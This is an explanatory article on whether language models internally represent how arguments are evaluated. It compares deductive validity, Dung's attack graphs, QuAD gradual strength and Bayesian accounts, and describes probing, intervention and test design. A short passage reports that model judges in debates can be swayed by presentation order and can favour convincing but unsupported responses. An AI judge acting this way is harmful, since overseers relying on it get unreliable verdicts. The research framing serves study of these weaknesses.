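# Do language models represent how arguments are evaluated, and how can one test for it?

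## What it means to represent the evaluation of an argument

An argument offers one or more premises as reasons for a conclusion, and to evaluate it is to judge how well those reasons support the conclusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give such judgments when users ask for them. Researchers disagree about what produces these judgments. A model may have internal states that it uses to evaluate arguments, much as a person following a debate keeps track of who has answered whom. Or it may reproduce the wording and conversational habits that usually accompany good arguments in the text it learned from. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments on the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

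Suppose Ana argues that a bridge is safe to reopen because the inspectors found no cracks in it. Ben objects that the inspectors' gauge was faulty, so their finding shows nothing. Ana replies that the inspectors replaced the gauge before they started. Someone who follows the exchange would accept Ana's argument at first, drop it after Ben's objection, and accept it again after her reply. Ben attacks the step from Ana's premise to her conclusion, without claiming that the bridge is unsafe. One argument attacks another when it counts against it, and supports another when it counts in its favour. Ana's reply adds no new evidence about the bridge, but it defeats Ben's objection and so makes her first argument acceptable again, which philosophers call reinstatement. To judge the exchange, a person has to keep track of what supports what, what each objection attacks, and which arguments are still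 acceptable after each turn.

A simpler method, siding with whoever spoke last, also gets all three verdicts right. The two methods give different verdicts if Ana replies instead that the gauge was made in Germany, because she still has the last word but Ben's objection now stands. Much of the experimental work on this subject consists of finding swaps like that one.

### Four things a verdict may follow

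A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, whatever the subject matter. Ana's first argument is not valid, since a bridge without cracks may have rusted bearings. It becomes valid if she adds the premise that every bridge in which inspectors find no cracks is safe to reopen. That premise is false, but a valid argument can have false premises.

A statement, here usually the conclusion, is plausible if it fits what is known of the world. The argument from "all bridges float" and "the Golden Gate is a bridge" to "the Golden Gate floats" is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. People find it hard to judge validity separately from plausibility, and they endorse an invalid syllogism more readily when they believe its conclusion. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes experiments by Lampinen and colleagues that found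 the same pattern in language models. The content effect is this shift in validity judgments caused by the plausibility of the conclusion.

Most everyday arguments are invalid, but some are still good because they are strong, meaning that their premises, if true, give substantial reason to accept the conclusion. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scheme from Wachsmuth and colleagues in which logical quality means that the premises are worthy of acceptance, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. The scheme has a separate category for how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement, which includes whether it rebuts counterarguments. Ana's reply improves her argument in this second category but adds nothing to what she said about cracks.

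Persuasiveness is the power to move an audience, and Wachsmuth's scheme divides it into qualities such as the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity and arrangement. People can be persuaded by incorrect arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged debates, many of which the researchers had manipulated to exploit a known bias. The judges who reported the highest confidence ruled correctly less than half the time, and judges who knew the bias by name were no better at resisting it.

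This matters in practice because people already use models as judges. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 284 debates for argument quality, among other things. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a Claude model decided whether replies from several models, including itself, had caught the flaw in a fallacious argument. Consistent scores don't guarantee that a judge is tracking the right property. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a report on a debate competition for AI systems, warns that several model judges can agree in favoring a convincing response that the evidence does not support. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), 20 model configurations decided 15 real appeal cases on which the human judges had split, with other models arguing each side. The stronger advocate typically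 won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, which might be a good sign if the stronger advocate gave better reasons. But reversing the order in which the two sides appeared changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, even though order should not affect which argument is better.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, weighted by relevance, and further computation transforms the result. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The model uses the final activation to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary.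 After the text "The inspectors found no cracks, so the bridge is", for example, "safe" will presumably score higher than "purple". If a user asks whether an argument is valid and insists on YES or NO, the verdict depends on which of those two tokens scores higher.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern these computations, to reduce its prediction errors on a body of text that can run to trillions of words. A second stage trains the model on sample conversations and on replies that people have ranked, which turns it into a chatbot. This stage is a likely source of conversational habits, such as conceding politely when a user objects.

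A system trained to predict words may do more than predict words. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude otherwise from the training alone, because this mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Learning general structure can improve prediction. Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that a model is too small to store most of its training text, so it has to guess, and guessing well requires a grasp of how statements bear on one another. There is also direct evidence that networks can move from rote learning to something more general. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then abruptly begins to succeed on them after much further training.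 The network's internal complexity often falls at the same time, as one would expect if a compact rule had replaced the memorised examples.

But a model can also predict well by using many local rules. Researchers trained a small network only on move records from the board game Othello, and they could read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activation for one square, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board. The network seemed to have a proper model of the game, but later work, which Millière and Buckner also report, found that it used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules that usually add up to the right answer.

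Arguments are a harder case than Othello in one respect. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, so a model that predicts moves accurately will also predict legal ones. In ordinary text, people concede to bad arguments and ignore good ones, so predicting what they write next doesn't always require judging the argument correctly. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a model learns a distinction only if it helps prediction. Distinguishing valid arguments from persuasive ones will sometimes help, for instance in textbooks and proofs, but perhaps hardly at all in a comment thread.

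### Three hypotheses

This leaves three accounts of what a model does when it judges an argument.

A language model may judge arguments by relying on memorised conversational patterns. "Correlation is not causation" tends to precede a successful objection, and "fair point" tends to follow one, so a model with enough such associations will often be right. If a model works this way, its verdicts should be accurate when the wording is familiar and become unreliable when an experimenter rewords the argument without changing its structure. Its internal representations of arguments with the same form but different wording should also have little in common.

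The model may compute an explicit logical or probabilistic rule. Candidates include classical logic, probability theory and argumentation semantics, which are formal rules that determine which arguments in a network of attacks and supports are acceptable, or how acceptable each is. The rule is explicit in the sense that a logician could write it down, though nobody expects to find it spelled out in the weights. This hypothesis would succeed if the model's evaluations agreed closely with one particular account across all subject matters, especially on items where rival accounts disagree, and if the model had an internal quantity that behaved as the account's own quantity should.

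A model may instead have a working theory, meaning a way of judging arguments that carries over to new wording and new topics but matches no textbook rule. For example, it might lower its rating of every argument that has ever faced an objection by a regular amount that no formal account prescribes, whatever the topic. This hypothesis is the easiest to misuse, because one can call any set of errors a theory after the fact. It is supported only if a description fitted to some of the model's verdicts predicts its verdicts on new items better than the textbook rules do.

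Martin Davies drew a similar distinction in 1990 between a system that merely conforms to a rule, one that contains the rule as an explicit statement, and one that has tacit knowledge of it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the distinction to language models. Tacit knowledge requires a causal common factor, a single internal structure through which the system handles all the cases that fall under the rule. A system that has memorised its answers handles each case separately, though its behaviour can be indistinguishable from that of a system with tacit knowledge. A system could have tacit knowledge of a textbook rule or a working theory, but a memorised list of answers does not qualify.

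A single model may do more than one of these things. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a language model can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but its knowledge of the world can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable.

Some readers will think this inquiry is premature until we know whether models understand language at all. Søgaard distinguishes five positions in that dispute. One holds that models have only syntax, patterns of which word forms follow which. A more moderate one grants them inferential semantics, a command of the relations between pieces of text, but no reference to anything outside text. The other three add reference. One attributes it to internal models that resemble the world in structure, another to membership in the chains of human communication that give names their bearers, and the narrowest grants it only to chatbots that have learned from human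 feedback. Søgaard favours a sixth position, that models have both inferential and referential semantics and that reference has both internal and external sources.

Little of this needs to be settled for validity, because validity is a relation between statements and so belongs to inferential semantics. Søgaard argues that one can deny models inferential semantics only by supposing that they memorised all their inferences. This is the most extreme form of the memorised-patterns hypothesis, and models' ability to handle unseen text counts against it. The argument defeats that form, but a model could still have many moderately general habits and no unified way of judging arguments, as the Othello network shows. The dispute over reference matters more for plausibility and the acceptability of premises, because both depend on facts about actual bridges.

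### Three levels of evidence

The weakest evidence that a model has a property is that it behaves as if it did, because too many explanations fit the same behaviour. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may be using the ears or the pupils, and only an unusual animal, such as a dog with slitted pupils, will show which. Behaviour is more misleading in Suttle and Lillis's court cases, where the judge that advocates could sway least was GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting. That judge also changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order of the parties changed, so it probably resisted the stronger advocate because it could not tell which advocate was stronger, rather than because it had firm views of its own.

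Next comes evidence that the property can be read from activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether an argument is valid, from the activations alone. One can state what a successful probe establishes in terms of information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard definition: the information that an internal state R carries about a feature z is

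I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) is the entropy of R, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(R | z) is the surprise that remains once z is known. The quantity is the same with R and z exchanged. If half the arguments in a test are valid, validity has an entropy of one bit. Now imagine an internal state that registers only whether the conclusion is plausible, and a test set in which 75% of the valid arguments have plausible conclusions and 25% of the invalid ones do. That state carries about 0.19 bits of information about validity, and a probe on it will classify three arguments in four correctly. It has nothing to do with logic.

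Neuroscience faced this problem first. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if a classifier can decode something from neural activity, the activity represents it. They object that a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, including differences the brain never uses. For example, region V5/MT+ specialises in motion, yet classifiers decode motion more accurately from scans of the primary visual cortex (86% against 65% in one study). A failure to decode does not show that a region lacks the information either, since recordings from single neurons have shown information about the identity of faces in regions where scans revealed none.

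Part of this problem comes from the coarseness of brain scans and does not arise with language models, because researchers can record every activation exactly. But a classifier trained on those activations can still use any signal that separates the classes. Timing is another problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study that questioned a model about a secret value and treated the readout as a belief the model had held before the question. The readout may show only what the model favours at the time of the readout. Similarly, a probe placed just before the answer to "Is this argument valid?" may pick up the coming YES, which would not show how the model reached that answer.

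The strongest evidence is that the model uses the information the probe reads. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. Budding discusses work by Meng and colleagues, who altered a model's stored association so that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin. The model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the edit had affected text well beyond the original sentence, as one would expect from a common factor rather than a memorised string. The equivalent test for arguments would be to find a state that seems to carry validity, change it, and check whether verdicts flip in the same direction for arguments about bridges, whales and tax. Researchers have come closest to this kind of evidence for validity in a single step of inference, and the evidence is weakest for the defeat and reinstatement of one argument by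 another.

### The capacity to be wrong

Many philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Philosophers have long discussed the last criterion. If flies, and sometimes bees, set off a certain state in a frog's brain, one could say that the state means "fly or bee", and then it is never wrong. Calling the response to a bee an error requires a standard for what the state is supposed to track. The usual candidate is the state's function, as set by evolution or, in a network, by training.

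Yetman omits this criterion and offers four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. For example, someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will get lost in a regular way but still has a map of the city. On this view, a model could represent validity even if all its verdicts on arguments were wrong.

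The requirement that a representation can be wrong is useful even to those who side with Yetman, because it suggests an experiment. Millière and Buckner describe it for grammar. When a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, one checks whether the probe also reads "plural" from the activations and, if so, whether correcting the activations corrects the verb. The same test can be applied when a model calls an invalid argument valid. If the probe also reads "valid", and correcting the activations corrects the answer, the model misjudged the argument. If the probe reads "invalid", the error arises later in the computation, perhaps from a tendency to agree with the user.

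But the frog's problem arises here too. A model that approves of a persuasive fallacy may have a state that tracks validity but misrepresents the fallacy as valid. It may equally have a state whose function, given the human replies the model learned to predict, is to track whatever people accept, and in that case the state is accurate. A set of arguments in which the valid ones are also the persuasive ones cannot distinguish these possibilities.

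## The rival accounts of argument evaluation and where their predictions differ

The explicit rules that a model might follow give the same verdicts on many ordinary arguments, so a model that matches one rule on those arguments will usually match the others too. One short exchange is enough to show most of the differences between the rules.

A driver argues that the traffic app reports the bridge closed, so it is closed (A). A passenger objects that the app has shown wrong data all day (B). The driver replies that the fault affected another city (C). B attacks only the step from the app's report to the closure, leaving open whether the bridge is closed. C attacks B similarly, because the app did fail, but a failure in another city is no reason to distrust it here. What should one think of A after each turn?

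### Deductive validity

Logicians write Φ ⊨ α ("Φ entails α") when the argument from the premises Φ to the conclusion α is valid. A is invalid because the app could report a closure while the bridge is open. It stays invalid when B and then C are added to the premises, since an app that works properly in this city can still make a mistake.

The deductive verdict on A stays the same throughout the exchange, whether or not we add the premise the driver left unstated. People leave out premises they find obvious, and Besnard and Hunter (2008), in *Logical Argumentation*, add these before treating something as a deductive argument. In their example, Chemnitz can't host the Summer Olympics because it is a small city and only a major city can host them. The conclusion follows only with the unstated premise that a small city is not a major one. The driver's unstated premise would be that whenever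 the app reports a closure, there is one. Adding it makes A valid, and A stays valid after B and C, because extra premises never make a valid argument invalid. B gives a reason to think the added premise is false, but that doesn't make A invalid.

Deductive logic can describe objections. Besnard and Hunter define an argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩ in which the premises Φ entail α, are consistent, and include nothing superfluous. The premises must be consistent because contradictory premises entail everything. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion denies some of the other's premises. With the missing premises filled in, B undercuts A and C undercuts B. All three arguments are then valid, so we need a rule about the pattern of attacks to decide which survive.

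### Attack graphs

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied such a rule. Dung ignores the content of arguments and represents only which arguments attack which, as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. In the bridge exchange, one arrow runs from B to A and another from C to B.

A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S. An argument is acceptable with respect to S if S contains an attacker for each of its attackers, or in other words if S defends it. The characteristic function F takes a set and returns everything that the set defends:

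F(S) = {a : S defends a}.

The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing. The first step adds the arguments that have no attackers, since the empty set defends only those, and the second adds the arguments that they defend.

- With A alone, F(∅) = {A} and F({A}) = {A}, so A is in.
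- With A and B, F(∅) = {B} and F({B}) = {B}, so A is out.
- With all three, F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so A is in again.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, wrote out the same procedure as a series of labelling steps to train language models on it. The procedure labels every unattacked argument IN and every argument that those attack OUT. It then labels an argument IN once all its attackers are OUT, and repeats. Any argument still unlabelled at the end is undecided.

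Grounded semantics can leave arguments undecided when attacks run in a circle. Suppose the passenger doesn't accept that the fault was elsewhere, so that B and C attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and A, B and C are all undecided. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are conflict-free sets that defend all their members and are not contained in any larger such set. Here they are {A, C} and {B}. A cautious reasoner accepts only arguments in every preferred extension, which here means none, while a credulous one accepts any argument in at least one.

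The grounded and preferred semantics differ on an arrangement called floating reinstatement. In an example from Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues' *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), someone argues that Cody can't escape by flying because Cody does not fly. The objection is that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, so not a bird, and another is that Cody is a cat, so not a bird. The replies contradict each other, but either would defeat the objection. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. There are two preferred extensions, one with the rabbit and one with the cat. The original argument belongs to both, so even the cautious reasoner accepts it under the preferred semantics. Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* treats the various semantics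 as different ways of handling reinstatement, so a model that reinstates arguments might be following any of several of them.

### Gradual strength

Grounded semantics gives A the same status after C is added as it had before B was added. Gradual semantics give each argument a number, so they can express the view that an argument with an answered objection is slightly weaker than one that never faced an objection. One gradual semantics is QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate). *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used QuAD as the standard for ranking the arguments in a debate and found that four language models agreed with it only moderately.

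In QuAD each argument a starts with a weight θ(a) between 0 and 1. If it has attackers and no supporters, its final strength is

σ(a) = θ(a) × ∏ (1 − σ(b)),

where the product runs over the arguments b that attack a. An attacker's own strength enters the formula, so a weak objection does less damage than a strong one. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a weight of 0.5, because their debates came without weights. On the same assumption the bridge exchange works out as follows.

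- With A alone, σ(A) = 0.5.
- After B, σ(B) = 0.5 and σ(A) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.
- After C, σ(C) = 0.5, σ(B) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and σ(A) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

A gets back half of what it lost. It would recover fully only if B's strength fell to zero, which requires C to have the maximum strength of 1. Other gradual semantics put the three values in the same order but give different amounts. For example, *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) describes the h-categoriser, which sets an argument's strength to 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' strengths. The h-categoriser gives A the values 1, 0.5 and 0.67, so A recovers only a third of its loss.

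The rules also differ in how they treat support. In QuAD, an argument with supporters and no attackers has the strength 1 − (1 − θ(a)) × ∏ (1 − σ(c)), where c ranges over its supporters. If it has both supporters and attackers, its strength is the average of the support and attack formulas. This averaging means that an attacker with no strength can still weaken an argument. For example, an argument of weight 0.5 with one supporter of strength 0.5 has a strength of 0.75. Adding an attacker of strength zero lowers this to 0.625, the average of 0.75 and the attack formula's 0.5. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses a later variant, DF-QuAD, which leaves the argument at 0.75. The two rules agree when an argument has only attackers, as in the bridge exchange, but a supported argument with a zero-strength attacker can distinguish them.

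QuAD works only on graphs without circles, so it gives no verdict at all on the replies about the rabbit and the cat.

### Bayesian argument strength

In a Bayesian account, the probabilities used to evaluate an argument depend on its content. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, presented this account as a theory of the traditional fallacies, which they saw as forms of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a poor argument. An example of the same form in Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), *Argument Content and Argument Source*, is that a drug is safe because the *Lancet* has reported 50 studies that found no side effects. This argument is much better, because 50 studies would probably have found side effects if there were any.

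The theory treats the conclusion as a hypothesis h and the reason as evidence e. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that one should assign to h after learning e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / [P(e | h) P(h) + P(e | ¬h) P(¬h)].

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the evidence, and ¬h means that h is false. The likelihood ratio, P(e | h) / P(e | ¬h), measures how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of h unchanged.

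In the bridge example the evidence is a report, and the app may or may not be reliable today. If r is the probability that it is reliable, then

P(report | h) = P(report | h, reliable) × r + P(report | h, unreliable) × (1 − r),

and similarly for ¬h. Suppose the prior probability of a closure is 0.5, a reliable app reports correctly 80% of the time, and an unreliable one is no better than a coin flip. Suppose too that r is 0.9 at first, 0.2 after the passenger's objection and 0.8 after the driver's reply.

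- After A, the probability of the report is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.77 if the bridge is closed, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.23 if it is open.
- After B, the figures are 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.44.
- After C, they are 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.74 and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26.

With a prior of 0.5 the priors cancel, and each pair adds up to 1, so the probability of a closure is the first figure of the pair, which gives 0.77, 0.56 and 0.74. The likelihood ratios are about 3.3, 1.3 and 2.8. B lowers the probability almost to the prior but not below it, because discrediting a report of a closure is no evidence that the bridge is open.

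Unlike the other accounts, the Bayesian account gives the prior a role. If bridges are rarely closed and the prior is 0.1, the same three likelihood ratios give probabilities of 0.27, 0.12 and 0.24. For a Bayesian, then, the plausibility of a conclusion should affect how strongly one believes it after hearing the argument, but not whether one judges the argument valid. An experimenter who asks a model "how convincing is this?" and finds a content effect hasn't necessarily found an error. How much the report should change one's mind is a third question, and the likelihood ratio that measures this doesn't depend on the prior.

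An argument can also be valid but weak in the Bayesian sense. "The bridge is closed, because the bridge is closed" is valid, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion, because they doubt the premise just as much.

The formula multiplies content and source, so strong evidence should gain more from a good source than weak evidence does, at least away from the extremes of the scale. Hahn and colleagues tested this prediction by giving 97 sixth-form students short dialogues. In one, the speaker called a drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students rated how convinced the listener should be. Better sources and more evidence both raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra gain was statistically reliable but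 much smaller than either effect alone. The result shows that people's judgments share a qualitative feature with the Bayesian rule, but it doesn't show that people compute the rule.

### The last speaker wins

Dung introduces the theory with an old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In the theory, an argument has the last word when no undefeated argument attacks it, regardless of who spoke most recently. Siding with whoever spoke last applies the saying more crudely, though it also gave the right verdicts on Ana and Ben's exchange.

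As in that exchange, an irrelevant reply reveals the habit. Suppose the driver tells the passenger that the app got a new logo last month, and call this reply C′. It attacks nothing, so only a model with the habit would accept A after it. C and C′ can be nearly identical in length and tone, so the pair is also a good starting point for an intervention on the model's activations.

Changing the order of the turns gives another test. The driver mentions at the start that today's app fault is in another city, and the passenger then objects that the app has shown wrong data all day. The attacks are the same, but now the passenger speaks last. A third variation adds the premise that there is a closure whenever the app reports one, and lets the passenger object.

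| Exchange | Deductive validity of A | Grounded status of A | QuAD strength of A | Bayesian probability of closure | Last speaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | invalid | in | 0.50 | 0.77 | accept |
| A, B | invalid | out | 0.25 | 0.56 | reject |
| A, B, C | invalid | in | 0.375 | 0.74 | accept |
| A, B, C′ | invalid | out | 0.25 | 0.56 | accept |
| A, C, B | invalid | in | 0.375 | 0.74 | reject |
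| A with the added premise, then B | valid | out | 0.25 | 0.56 | reject |

The Bayesian figure in the last row is based on the assumption that the driver's assertion alone does not lead the listener to give the added premise any credence. The row with the reversed order needs careful wording, because a passenger who raises the fault after hearing that it was elsewhere may seem to be disputing the driver's claim, and then B and C attack each other.

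C′ catches only a crude habit, and would miss a model that checks whether the last reply answers an objection but not whether any other objection remains. To test for this, one can have the passenger raise two independent objections and the driver answer only the first. The passenger might object that the app has shown wrong data all day and that it is displaying last year's roadworks. A is then out under grounded semantics, and its QuAD strength is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.19. A model with this habit would still accept A, because the last reply was relevant and successful.

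### How people judge reinstated arguments

Since models learn from human text, their judgments might follow the human pattern rather than any of the formal rules. Rahwan and colleagues measured that pattern with arguments much like the one about the bridge. In one sequence, the first argument was that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. The second was that Alex changed the battery today, so it is working. The third was that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Twenty people, approached in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai, worked through six such sequences and, after each stage, rated the conclusion of the first argument from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

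The average rating was 5.9 for the first argument alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply. A rating of 4 meant "as false as true", so the objection took people from fairly confident to undecided. The reply reversed about 63% of the drop. Both the recovery and the remaining shortfall were statistically significant. Validity predicts no change, and grounded and preferred semantics predict a complete recovery. The gradual rules correctly predict that the rating is highest for the first argument alone, lowest after the objection and in between after the reply.

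Rahwan and colleagues suggested that participants in such experiments hold back their own doubts about the arguments until the experimenter raises an objection, after which other doubts arise. Their own data may point to a simpler explanation. To check that the replies worked, they had asked 18 other people to rate the objections. Confidence in an objection's conclusion was 5.1 when the objection stood alone and 4.1 after the reply. The replies weakened the objections but did not fully defeat them, so the objections should still have lowered confidence in the original arguments somewhat.

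In a second study, 47 people in two groups judged either simple or floating reinstatement. The philosopher John Horty had reported, without a formal survey, that most people who saw a floating example were suspicious of its conclusion. Rahwan and colleagues found no such suspicion, since contradictory replies restored the first argument about as well as a single reply did. This supports preferred over grounded semantics, although a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small.

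In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first study online with 130 people, of whom 103 finished. The first argument scored 5.61 alone and 5.21 after the reply, so the incomplete recovery is probably real. Two further groups of 130 tested the idea about held-back doubts. One group saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could surprise them, and still rated the first argument only 5.12 on average. The other group first read the general rules behind the arguments, for instance that a car's battery works if someone changed it the same day. If the shortfall came from people suddenly thinking of new objections, reading the rules first should have lowered the first rating and raised the last, closing the gap. Instead, both ratings rose and the gap remained.

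Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues hesitate to conclude that people regard an unattacked argument as better than a defended one. The objection "the battery is working" and the premise "the battery is not working" contradict each other, so a participant could reasonably see them as attacking each other. On that reading, A is no longer accepted under grounded semantics, so a lower rating makes sense. Cramer and Guillaume (2019) also studied which semantics best predicts people's judgments, and an earlier experiment of theirs found that some participants do read the attacks this way. Participants also always saw the first argument first, and this order may have affected the ratings.

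The bridge exchange avoids part of this problem, because B doesn't deny anything the driver said about the app's report. But the human results make a partial recovery in a model harder to interpret. A model that rates A high, then low, then most of the way back up could be applying a gradual rule or a Bayesian one, or predicting how a person would answer. The sizes of the drop and recovery might distinguish these possibilities, provided that the sizes each account predicts are specified in advance.

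### Can a Bayesian account be wrong?

A critic may object that one can always choose the probabilities to suit the verdict. In the bridge example the probability of a closure is 0.5 + 0.3r, so the right values of r will fit any three verdicts between 0.5 and 0.8, in any order. A different prior will fit verdicts outside that range. Nobody measured the reliabilities r = 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, so a model's verdicts of 0.77, 0.56 and 0.74 would not confirm the account.

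The objection is correct but limited, and it also applies to QuAD. With free weights, A's strength after C is θ(A) × (1 − θ(B) × (1 − θ(C))). On a scale from 0 to 1, the human averages of 5.9, 4.0 and 5.2 become 0.82, 0.50 and 0.70. Weights of 0.82 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.63 for C reproduce these exactly, which is unsurprising because the formula has three free weights to match three averages.

A better test takes B's strength from the people who rated the objections separately. On the same scale, their ratings put it at 0.68 alone and 0.52 after the reply. With those values, QuAD predicts that A should fall to 0.26 and recover to 0.39, which is 2.6 and 3.4 on the seven-point scale. The actual ratings were 4.0 and 5.2. The comparison is rough, since confidence in an objection's conclusion may not be the same thing as the objection's strength, and different people gave the two sets of ratings.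 Even so, QuAD no longer fits perfectly when its weights don't come from the verdicts.

In QuAD, whatever the weights are, an argument can't end up stronger after an attack and a reply than it was at the start. The Bayesian account allows an increase. If the driver's reply shows that engineers have just checked the app in this city, r could rise to 0.95 and the probability of a closure to 0.785. Rahwan and colleagues thought beforehand that people might show such an increase, but the people they tested didn't.

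Defenders of the Bayesian account answer the critic by fixing the probabilities before testing the predictions. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes two ways of doing this. Harris, Hsu and Madsen used arguments of the form "this policy is a bad idea, because Hitler had the same policy", on topics such as transport, economics and a smoking ban. Participants first rated how convinced a listener should be. Later they estimated what proportion of bad policies, and what proportion of good ones, Hitler had been responsible for. These estimates gave P(e | h) and P(e | ¬h). With no free parameters, the Bayesian predictions accounted for 92% of the variance in ratings across topics. However, the study used only five topics, and participants gave their estimates after their ratings, so they may have adjusted the estimates to agree with the ratings.

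Researchers can also test the Bayesian account by building the probabilities into the task. Harris and Hahn told participants that police were searching a city for a body, and showed them a map of 100 squares on which witnesses of known reliability had marked possible locations. The map and the reliabilities determine the right answer. The Bayesian model predicted 91% of the variance in people's judgments, and a rival model that averaged the reports did much worse. These results are stronger evidence for the Bayesian account than an earlier fit that accounted for 99% of the variance in conditional reasoning, because the researchers in that earlier work fitted the model to the data.

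An experimenter can base the predictions for a language model on its own answers to other questions. The experimenter asks how likely it is that a given bridge is closed, how often a working traffic app is right, how likely the app is to be reliable here if it has shown wrong data all day, and how likely it is to be reliable here if that fault was in another city. The experimenter asks each question in a separate conversation with no shared memory, so the model can't adjust its estimates to fit its verdicts, as the participants in the Hitler study could. Bayes' theorem then gives one prediction for each stage of the exchange. If the model's answers match the figures used above but it puts the probability of a closure at 0.95 after C, the prediction has failed.

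The same reliability estimate must also apply to everything else the app reports that day, such as a closed tunnel or a jam on the ring road. A model that used a single estimate of the app's reliability would lower its confidence in all these reports after the passenger's objection, by amounts that depend on the prior for each. Fitting many verdicts with one free number leaves much less room for adjustment than fitting each verdict with its own.

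A defender of the probabilistic account could still respond to a failed prediction by claiming that the probabilities the model states are not the ones it uses. Models may well answer a direct question about reliability through a different process from the one that produces their verdicts. The experimenter can limit this defence by fixing the questions before collecting any verdicts, and by asking them in several wordings to see whether the estimates are stable. Similarly, the experimenter has to decide which attacks are mutual before testing grounded semantics, and which unstated premises to add before testing validity.

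## Testing model judgments where the accounts disagree

A useful test item is one for which the rival accounts imply different verdicts, such as the bridge exchange in which the driver answers the passenger's objection by mentioning the app's new logo. The experimenter records each account's prediction for every item before running the model.

The prompt should contain the arguments but not the graph of attacks and supports, so that the model has to identify that the passenger is objecting, and to what. If the prompt includes "B attacks A", the model only has to apply a rule.

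If an account gives plain verdicts, such as valid or invalid, the score can be the percentage of items on which the model agrees with it. Accounts that give strengths need another kind of score, because nobody knows how a model's "7 out of 10" translates into a QuAD strength of 0.375. Researchers therefore compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation for n arguments without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

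where d is the difference between an argument's ranks in the two lists. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. After the driver's reply, QuAD ranks the three arguments C, A, B. A model that ranks them A, C, B scores 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Kendall's τ takes the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, which here gives (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

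The experimenter also has to choose the wording of the question and the form of the answer before running the test. Both affect the results, so someone who tries twenty prompts and reports only the best one has partly chosen the conclusion.

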